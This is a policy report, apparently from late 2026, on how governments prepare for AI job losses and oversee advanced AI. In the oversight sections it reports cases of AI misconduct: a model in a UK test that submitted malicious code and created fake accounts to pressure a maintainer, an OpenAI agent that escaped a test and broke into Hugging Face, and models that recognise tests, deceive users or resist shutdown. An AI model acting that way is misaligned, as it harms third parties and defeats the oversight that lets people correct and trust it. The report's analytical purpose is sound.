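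Covid also hit every state and almost every industry at once. AI could displace workers in one occupation this year and another the next, so that members of Congress never all hear from desperate constituents at the same time. An emergency response is least likely when job losses are staggered like this, which is the pattern that current data most resemble.

Unemployment insurance could also run short of money. States build up reserves from employer taxes in good times and spend them in bad ones, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Unemployment Insurance* explains. This works if the bad times end. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* warns that AI could permanently reduce the number of workers paying into social programmes while more people need help. There is no sign of this yet. If it happened, Congress would have to tax something other than jobs, such as profits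 or data centres.

The past also gives some reason to doubt that warnings alone will be enough. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) notes that people discussed the risks of earlier upheavals, such as increased trade, though they didn't fully foresee the effects. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, but in July 2022 it let the programme lose its power to accept new groups of workers.

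## Preparation to oversee advanced AI and respond to failures

To oversee advanced AI, a government has to learn what a system can do, make the developer report problems, decide whether to act, and respond when something fails. Britain tests models well but cannot compel a company to hand one over. The United States has blocked models but has no settled procedure for deciding when to do so. The European Union has the strongest written powers but could not enforce them until August 2026.

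### Testing what a model can do

The British government founded its AI Security Institute in 2023. The American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times the American one because it also counts a $10 million loan, spread over two years, that brings the American total to about $15 million a year. The two comparisons imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million a year. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

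The American body began as the AI Safety Institute under Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and this autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged version that could properly test for catastrophic risks. It would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up. Even with the loan, the American centre's budget is about a fifth of the lowest annual figure, while the British institute's is just above that figure.

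Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that on 25 June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called that amount "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer offers another explanation, that House rules kept the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling. If the bill passes, Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate vote.

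The centre also lacks independence and authority, which a bigger budget would not fix. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The next head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Collins's *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (2026)). By November the centre still had no permanent leader (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)), and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)).

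Working closely with the White House might get news of a dangerous result to decision-makers sooner. But staff may hesitate to deliver bad news about a company the president favours, and nobody outside government can check their work without published reports.

Transformer describes the centre's staff as among the best technical experts in Washington, and they continue to test models. But the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that British testers found and none that the American centre found. The American centre may have given its findings to the companies privately, so this evidence is imperfect.

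The British institute's weakness is that it has no regulatory powers and relies on companies to share their models voluntarily. In September the White House asked for an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British could test them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). If a company agreed, the better-funded British institute would have to wait for the weaker American one, and British ministers would have no legal way to object.

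#### The limits of testing

Even a well-funded tester can miss a dangerous ability, because a model that behaves well only in tests could pass them all. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

Tests can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. In a security exercise in July 2026, the British institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access with its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted (UK AI Security Institute, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). A testing body therefore needs its own secure facilities, which partly explains the high set-up cost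 in the Federation's proposal.

### Making developers report

In the United States, the states set the binding rules. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) covers the laws in New York, California and Illinois. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) explains the Illinois audits.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
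| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

A safety framework is a document explaining how a developer will assess and limit the worst risks from its models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, so the laws mostly make an existing practice mandatory. The Illinois audits go further, because until now no state has required an outsider to check whether a company follows its framework.

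California also requires developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must regularly give the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This matters because a company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and may never release it.

The fines are small. California can charge up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The fines alone won't change companies' behaviour, but the laws still could, because a company that breaks its own published promises risks bad publicity and lawsuits.

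#### What counts as an incident

California's law also has a gap in its definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. When one of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, nobody was hurt, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it under that clause. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely, but a lawyer would need to judge whether it applied.

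OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who surveyed national security practitioners, note that the reports on that summer's incidents varied a lot in detail and rigour. A House subcommittee then asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. Even after the company published its account, officials were still trying to find out what had happened. A standard form and a legal deadline would have helped officials more than a large fine.

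#### The EU's stronger rules

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

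The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the Californian maximum for one violation. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its deadlines for reporting incidents depend on severity, from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Developers who sign the code have five days to report a serious security breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems. The code therefore covers such copying even when it injures nobody, unlike the Californian clause on loss of control.

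#### Washington's private arrangements

The federal government relies on agreements with companies. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it has not released the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Tucker wrote that this process could influence how companies develop advanced AI (*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, 2026). Technology executives signed a separate accord in September, on the day Trump signed an executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). That day Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

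The government can make private agreements without Congress, revise them within weeks, and use them to discuss weaknesses that would be dangerous to publish. But the public can't tell whether a company has broken an unpublished promise, and a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement when it becomes inconvenient.

Congress might also weaken the state laws. A draft federal bill from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override many of them while giving the testing centre a legal basis and adding some federal safety rules. Most Democrats thought the override was too broad, and Transformer judged that their opposition left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. A narrower override could be a fair exchange if the federal rules were at least as strong as the state laws they replaced.

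### Deciding what to do

The practitioners in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey thought the American government was poorly prepared to act on what it learned. Several wrote that it had no process for deciding what to do about a warning sign of loss of control. This view comes from optional written answers, so there is no percentage for it, and it is weaker evidence than the answers to questions that everyone saw.

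When respondents chose the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% included speed of response, 48% included legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% included coordination between government and companies. All three are institutional weaknesses that more powerful computers would not fix.

Respondents were also split on whether reliable warning signs would come before a system with human-level abilities, with 39% confident that they would and 39% sceptical. Asked whether operators could detect an agent that had exceeded its limits, step in, and restore safe behaviour, 48% said it depended entirely on how people had set up the system, and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible.

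Many respondents added that the government lacks the expertise to check what AI companies tell it. Officials who rely on a developer to tell them whether its model is dangerous can't easily overrule that developer.

#### How Washington blocked a model

In 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the Trump administration delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it. Officials took these drastic steps without a new law, so the claim that no mechanism exists for stopping a model goes slightly too far.

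The way they decided is less reassuring. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The testing centre seems to have examined Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and the centre's head was reportedly briefed on what it could do, but the tests apparently had little effect on the outcome. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff then pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access. The practitioners' complaint is therefore mostly right. The government could stop a model, but it had no agreed rule for what evidence should lead it to do so or who should decide.

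The Super Intelligence Force could become the group that makes such decisions. Its members include Vance, Bessent and its leader, Jay Clayton, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). A small group of senior officials can act within hours, which would help with the gap that respondents named most often. The group would still need to agree in advance which test results are alarming enough to justify stopping a model, because otherwise the same officials might still argue over whether to stop it.

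The EU has the clearest legal powers to act against a dangerous model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to a model, or withdraw it from the European market. These powers work well for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but they would do much less about one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### The attack on Britain's welfare department

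On 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, took its online services down after detecting a cyber incident. Two days later it confirmed that the incident was a deliberate attack (ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026)).

The attack soon became part of the argument about AI, and ministers described AI's role with different degrees of certainty (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Andy Burnham first told MPs that the attack's speed and nature "does indicate" the use of AI tools, then said later in the same answer that the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street said only that the evidence "suggested" AI had been used, and the work and pensions secretary said his department believed it had.

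| Point | Status at the start of December |
|---|---|
| Someone attacked the department deliberately | Confirmed |
| Benefit and pension payments continued | Confirmed |
| The attackers used AI tools | Suspected, with ministers more certain than the published evidence allows |
| The attackers took personal data | No evidence so far, though some affected systems held it |
| AI agents carried out the attack themselves | Unknown |
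| Who was responsible | Unknown, or at least not public |

The argument about speed is plausible but weak on its own, because attackers have used fast automated tools for decades. The government may have better evidence that it can't publish, but it hasn't said which agency made the assessment, so for now people have to take its word.

The response was mixed. Officials quickly shut down the online services and kept payments going, which mattered most to people who depend on them, but claimants lost online access for about a week. *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (Peters, 2026) reports that accounts were back by 3 December, though the department warned that access might still be interrupted. Many British workers would turn to Universal Credit if AI took their jobs, so weak cyber security could also undermine the country's preparation for unemployment.

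In a plan published in January, the government had already admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed for years and that it could not meet its 2030 target of protecting all public bodies from known weaknesses. It has repeatedly delayed a second plan, for the wider economy, which officials now aim to publish on 9 December. After the attack, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's defences.

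Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the growing number of AI-assisted attacks were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. This means ordinary measures, such as installing updates promptly, still help. It also supports the view that governments should spend on resilience whatever they expect AI to become.

However, the case is a poor guide to a loss of control over an AI model. The department could protect itself by switching off its own services, but if a model had copied itself onto computers in many countries, no single official could switch it off, and governments would first have to find the copies.

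### What the United States and China have agreed

An AI failure that crosses borders could be especially dangerous if it involves the United States and China, because each might mistake an accident for an attack by the other. In the survey of practitioners, 54% thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the two countries.

The most practical step so far came after a September 2026 summit, when the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). If an American model broke into Chinese systems, as models have already broken into American companies, officials could use the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the break-in.

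A crisis channel between governments doesn't take long to build, but getting people to use it is harder. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was working ten weeks later. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Both governments would also need to agree on which AI incidents to report, and a company might not tell its own government in time.

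The November talks in Shenzhen produced less that anyone can check. Trump's "joint guardrails" remain undefined, and China's written account supports human control only in general terms. Bessent described a more specific commitment, that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government's written statements include it.

Two years earlier, Biden and Xi had agreed on something narrower, that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was not a treaty and had no inspections, but both governments included it in their written accounts, so each could quote the other's words. It was easy to accept because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Of the practitioners, 96% took the same view, and in July 2026 a Senate committee approved language that would bar AI from any nuclear launch decision.

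Bessent's version would be much harder to keep. Armed forces increasingly use AI to choose targets and respond to attacks in seconds, and "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to switching the system on hours earlier. There is no written text, possibly because the two governments would have had to choose a meaning.

### Whether rules are coming too early

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI's risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn them into law. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the world's frameworks "still immature". Illinois has since passed its law and the EU has gained its enforcement powers, but that judgement still applies to Britain and the US federal government.

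This may not be entirely bad. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

#### Rules that missed their target

The EU's AI Act illustrates the danger of moving early. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, and designed it mainly around particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Legislators then had to add duties for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

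The Act's threshold for the most capable models may also be going out of date. It counts the calculations used in training, but Bengio and colleagues explain that developers now get large improvements by letting a model do more computing while it works on an answer. A training threshold doesn't measure that, so a model below the threshold could be more dangerous than one above it.

California's definition of an incident has a similar problem. The state passed its law in 2025, before the break-ins in the summer of 2026 showed that a model could escape without injuring anyone.

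Complying with the rules also costs money. A developer that operates in California, New York and the EU will face different deadlines and forms for the same incident. The New York law spares start-ups by covering only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and companies of that size can afford compliance staff. It would be a more serious problem if engineers spent their time documenting the risks named in a law while a different risk grew.

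#### Why waiting may not produce better rules

These objections are strong against rules that mandate a specific technical method or ban a type of model. They are much weaker against requirements that companies report and allow testing, because these requirements give governments evidence they lack. If reporting stays voluntary, companies decide how quickly governments get that evidence.

Amending a slightly flawed law can also be easier than passing a new one. The EU was able to add duties for general-purpose models fairly quickly because it already had a bill in progress. California requires officials to recommend each year whether to change which models and developers its law covers, and legislators could extend that review to the definition of an incident.

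Starting late is risky because laws take time to work. The EU took more than five years to go from its proposal to enforceable duties for advanced models. Illinois was much faster, but its first audits will come about 18 months after the governor signed the law. If METR's recent trend continues, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about thirtyfold in those 18 months.

Governments are also unlikely to use a delay to think carefully. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that perhaps nothing will happen for a while, and then a frightening incident might create sudden interest in strengthening the American testing centre. Legislators who write rules in the weeks after a disaster will know more about it, but they will have less time to consider whether the next one will be similar.

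## Public opinion and why warnings do not produce more preparation

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, so a lack of public concern can't be the main reason their government has prepared so little. But the concern is vague enough that a politician can share it without acting on it. Many people expect AI to harm the country but don't expect it to change their own lives much, and pollsters rarely ask them to choose between measures that cost money.

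### What people expect

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, 42% expected a negative effect, and about a third expected equal amounts of good and bad. But 57% thought AI would help medical research.

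Sixty-five percent of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans, even though a Republican president opposes strong rules. Any politician who wants to regulate AI more seems to have majority support in both parties.

The opening is smaller than it looks, because someone can want more AI regulation without having a view on particular rules or their costs. The question, printed in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount, without mentioning any rule or its cost. When the survey asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, a third of people weren't sure.

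People also expect AI to affect others more than themselves. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adults between 31 March and 2 April, and their answers became milder as the questions got closer to their own lives.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of jobs in the United States | 64% |
| AI will affect society a lot | 61% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs in my industry (workers only) | 41% |
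| I am concerned about losing my job, hours or pay to AI (workers only) | 36% |
| AI will affect my own life a lot | 19% |

These answers are consistent. If AI eliminated one job in ten, it would affect society a lot, but nine workers in ten would keep their jobs. The answers also help explain why so few people demand a better safety net, since most workers think someone else will need it.

The same survey suggests that people expect slow progress. In it, 34% thought AI was already better than professional software developers, and 37% thought it would be in ten years, a difference that could easily be chance. For driving, the shares were 14% and 22%. METR's tests show much faster progress, but people who expect this little improvement in a decade have no reason to hurry to prepare.

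Swedes gave similar answers in 2024, before AI agents could do much useful work. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports that 41% of 1,026 respondents expected AI to cause a major rise in unemployment. Only 28% thought it would ever do every kind of job as well as people, and they typically expected this to take more than 20 years. A quarter of the people invited took part, and they were probably more interested in AI than the rest.

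### How experts and other countries differ

AI experts expect faster progress than the public does, and they are much more optimistic about its effects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a 2024 Pew Research Center comparison of 1,013 experts and 5,410 adults from the general public. Of the experts, 73% thought AI would have a good effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. For the effect on the economy, the figures were 69% of experts and 21% of the public. Only 39% of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 64% of the public.

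The experts Pew surveyed had written for AI conferences or spoken at them. They know more about the technology than most people. But they have built careers on it, and a researcher with scarce skills has less to fear from automation than a cashier. Their optimism about jobs therefore deserves less weight than their knowledge of the systems.

The Forecasting Research Institute separately asked a panel of experts and members of the public for predictions instead of feelings. The typical expert thought AI would assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the typical member of the public thought 10%. (The AI Index gives the experts' figure as 80% in its opening highlights, which must be a mistake, because its chapter and chart have 18%.) Experts were also about 30 percentage points more likely to expect a very large technological change by 2040.

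The people who expect the biggest change from AI are fairly relaxed about it, and the people who are worried tend to think there is plenty of time. A politician who listens to either group can therefore find a reason to delay preparation.

The experts aren't always right. They gave AI a lower chance than the public did of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

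Attitudes toward AI vary a lot between countries. The AI Index reports an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in spring 2025. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% expected AI to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years, and people there were more excited than nervous. Americans and Europeans were less excited.

Ipsos also asked whether people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Only 31% of Americans did, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 39% in Great Britain, 54% across all the countries and 81% in Singapore. Low trust could explain some of the gap between wanting regulation and getting it, because a voter may want rules in general but doubt any rule their own government would write. High trust may also help explain why Singapore pays people to retrain in mid-career, though one country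 isn't enough to establish a link.

### What people do about it

Much less is known about whether people have changed their plans. Annenberg asked eight questions about AI, and none was about training, saving or choosing a different course of study. It did ask about use, which is a small form of preparation, and 67% said they had used AI at least a few times in the past month.

The clearest sign of changed behaviour comes from students. In autumn 2025 the Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments in North America, surveyed its members about enrolment, and 62% of respondents said fewer undergraduates were taking computing. Some students may be avoiding a subject that AI is good at. Others may have heard that technology companies were hiring fewer graduates, whether or not AI was the cause. Some have moved to degrees in AI itself.

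No comparable figure exists for savings, because the national accounts do not distinguish money a family saves out of fear of AI from money it saves for a new roof.

### Whether nearer dates persuade people

Politicians who want action tend to stress how soon the change will come, as Buttigieg did with his four years. The political scientists Anil Menon, of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang, of Syracuse University, used a survey experiment to test whether this works. Randomly chosen groups read different texts, so researchers can attribute differences in their answers to the texts.

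UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment from March 2024 in which Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace human workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group read no forecast.

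Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were and how much they worried about losing work. They also gave their views on several policies, including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, working or not), money for retraining and limits on automation.

The date made little difference. People who read that the change would come in 2026 were no more concerned about their jobs, and no more likely to support any of the policies, than people who read that it would come in 2060. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast and compared them with the control group, they found that the forecasts had raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but had not raised support for the policies.

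UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is slightly unclear on this point. It reports in one place that shorter timelines made people a little more anxious, and in another that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. The article's abstract is more reliable. In it, Menon and Zhang write that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern.

They suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable than an imminent date. That is possible, but the result is weak evidence for it. All three texts could have had similar small effects, with only one reaching statistical significance by chance.

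The experiment could also have missed small effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. For a policy that about half of people support, two groups of that size would have to differ by nearly 6 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The experiment would probably have missed a text that raised support for retraining by two points. It would probably have detected the large effect that politicians need if they hope to change the public mood with an earlier deadline.

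People who were unconcerned by the 2026 forecast were right. The year is nearly over, and most software engineers, teachers and nurses still have their jobs. Using a short deadline to get attention is risky, because people remember when the forecast proves wrong.

#### After the events of 2026

Since March 2024, AI agents have broken into real companies, ministers have blamed AI tools for an attack on Britain's welfare department, and a former Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction has reached an enormous audience. A paragraph in a survey is a weak warning by comparison. Local officials' support for regulation jumped after ChatGPT came out, so events may change views that a paragraph can't.

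Opinion about jobs, though, has barely changed. Ipsos asked people around the world in 2024 and again in 2025 how likely AI was to replace their current job within five years. In both years, 11% answered "very likely" and 56% said it was not likely, although AI improved a great deal in between.

The shocks of 2026 were also mostly about safety and security, which gave people a reason to want oversight of AI companies but little reason to want a basic income. Menon and Zhang's published policy results concern jobs and incomes, not oversight. Their finding therefore probably still holds for the safety net, at least until people see neighbours losing work. Repeating the experiment with new dates would be worthwhile and would cost little.

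### What voters reward

Even a worried public may not reward a politician who prepares. In their 2009 article *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found evidence of this by comparing presidential election results in American counties with federal spending on natural disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent money on relief after a disaster, but not where it had spent money on preparing for disasters.

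Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage, which made it a much better use of money than relief. By that estimate, a president who spent $10 million on flood defences would save the country about $150 million but win no votes for it, while one who spent nothing on defences and handed out relief after a flood would win some.

Voters needn't be foolish to behave like this. They can see the date and amount on a relief cheque, but they can't see a flood that was prevented. The benefit of preparing may also come ten years later, when a different party is in office and gets the credit.

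Voters don't reward disaster relief for long. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller studied the German government's generous response to the Elbe flood of 2002 and found that it raised the governing party's vote by about seven percentage points in the affected areas. About a quarter of that gain remained at the next election, in 2005, and none of it remained in 2009.

#### How far the comparison reaches

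This pattern gives politicians little electoral reason to sponsor the automatic triggers in Wyden's plan. If Congress passed them in 2027 and mass layoffs came in 2031, people would probably thank whoever was in office then. A politician who thinks only about votes would do better to wait and pass an emergency package, as Congress did in the pandemic.

But people would notice some kinds of preparation, such as higher regular unemployment benefits, which would reach those who lose a job next year for any reason. With rules for AI companies, the companies pay most of the cost directly, and most voters say they want more such rules. A governor can also claim credit for an AI safety law at a public signing ceremony. This may partly explain why California, New York and Illinois have passed AI oversight laws while benefits have hardly changed, although setting a reporting deadline also costs much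 less than paying benefits for longer.

Floods also differ from AI in that they recur, so officials and residents know roughly how often a river bursts its banks. Nobody has such a record for transformative AI, so voters who don't reward preparation for it may be sceptical rather than short-sighted. One disaster usually teaches people to prepare for the next, but a bad enough loss of control over AI would leave no survivors to learn that lesson or to vote for leaders who had prepared.

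How high AI ranks among voters' concerns also matters. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), taken at the November midterms, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. That left around three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI. Some of those who chose the economy may have been thinking about AI and jobs, but a candidate reading the results would have talked about grocery prices rather than AI.

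### What legislators have time for

Legislators can't prepare for something no one has explained to them. ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted Sobel's bill, has spent two years explaining superintelligence to British parliamentarians one at a time. Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, described it in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings. Parliamentarians attended 126 in person, and only staff attended the other 14. About 42% were for MPs, 35% for members of the House of Lords and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

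Most of these politicians had very little help. A British parliamentarian often has a staff of two to five, who deal with everything from bus services to foreign wars and have no time to look for technical papers. Many of the politicians were surprised to learn that AI models deceive users or resist being switched off without any engineer having programmed them to. Someone who assumes a programmer wrote the bad behaviour will also assume a programmer can delete it, and will see no need for a law.

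ControlAI asked each parliamentarian to support a short statement that mentions the risk of extinction, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, although staff and MPs who saw an early version had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

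The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and the rest came more easily. This suggests that many parliamentarians held back more from fear of looking odd than from disbelief, and the same may have been true in Congress.

One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A backbencher can't inspect a data centre or negotiate with China, and a warning is easy to forget when the listener has nothing to do about it. García Martínez now brings up practical steps much earlier in the meeting.

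#### How much the signatures show

This is a campaigner's account of her own campaign, so a second account is useful. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in doing good efficiently, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They are not fully independent of ControlAI. They disclose that they both belong to a volunteer group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI commented on their draft.

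One analysis counts 125 signatories to ControlAI's campaign by 5 May 2026, with about three full-time staff briefing British politicians. Just under half of the politicians they met who had not already signed did so afterwards. The analysis judges the campaign to be among the fastest it found. ControlAI's rate works out at about 94 signatories a year, compared with about 45 parliamentarians a year for Zero Hour, a climate campaign.

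The comparison is less favourable to ControlAI when limited to MPs, who have most of the power. Of its 125 signatories, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and roughly half of the other 93 sat in the Lords, so ControlAI signed up about 46 MPs in sixteen months. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about twelve months. That campaign had a popular cause and well-connected leaders, as lgonza and the co-author point out, so ControlAI still did well for a small group with an unfamiliar subject.

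Nobody knows how many parliamentarians would have signed without a briefing, since those who accept one are probably the most receptive. To measure a briefing's effect, ControlAI would have to choose at random which parliamentarians to invite first and compare them with those still waiting.

Signing a statement also takes much less commitment than legislating. In March 2026 Sobel tabled an amendment to the government's cyber security bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, about a quarter of the number who had signed the statement. Some may have preferred other wording or not known about the amendment, but support still fell when the proposal was for a specific ministerial power.

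### Industry money and the race with China

AI companies have far more lobbyists than their critics do. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI alone in 2024. That count overstates the lobbying on AI, because Amazon's 126 lobbyists presumably spend much of their time on deliveries and warehouses.

lgonza and a co-author reviewed British ministers' published diaries from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, the industry had nearly nine voices for every one from outside it. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies that may invest in the country, and ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers. But ministers who hear from developers five times a week will know the developers' objections to a new law very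 well.

American companies can also spend on elections. García Martínez cites a New York Times report that technology companies and investors planned to put up to $200 million into two super PACs before the 2026 midterms. A super PAC is a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. These two aimed to unseat politicians they thought did too little to support AI development.

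OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, estimated the cost of the 2022 federal elections at about $8.9 billion, so $200 million would be roughly 2% of the spending on a midterm. But a super PAC can put millions into a single primary where few people vote. It may not need to do this often, because if every member of Congress fears being the next target, a few examples will keep many of them quiet. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

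Election spending can't fully explain weak preparation, because Britain strictly limits what parties and candidates can spend and has no general law on advanced AI either. The technology industry also has little reason to oppose longer unemployment benefits unless Congress makes it pay for them, as Kelly's and Wyden's plans would.

Rivalry with China is also only a partial explanation. It helps to explain weak federal oversight because it is a serious obstacle to slowing down AI developers. But giving a laid-off claims clerk 52 weeks of unemployment benefits instead of 26 would not delay any American model. A government worried about the race could even see better benefits as a way to keep workers from turning against the technology. The neglect of the safety net has other causes, such as its cost and the low political reward for improving it.

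### The votes on data centres

Americans do act on some issues related to AI. By 13 November, local voters had decided 47 ballot measures about data centres in 2026, and 46 of the results limited data centre development, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). Voters in ten states decided 41 of these measures on 3 November, the day of the midterms, and went against data centres in 40.

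Not all of the 40 were restrictions that passed. In 13 cases voters turned down something that would have helped or endorsed a data centre. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists what they did:

| Result on 3 November | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full or partial bans | 17 |
| Approved six-month pauses | 3 |
| Approved rules on zoning, local votes or financial guarantees | 5 |
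| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |
| Defeated non-binding statements of support | 7 |
| Defeated changes that would have helped particular projects or sites | 6 |

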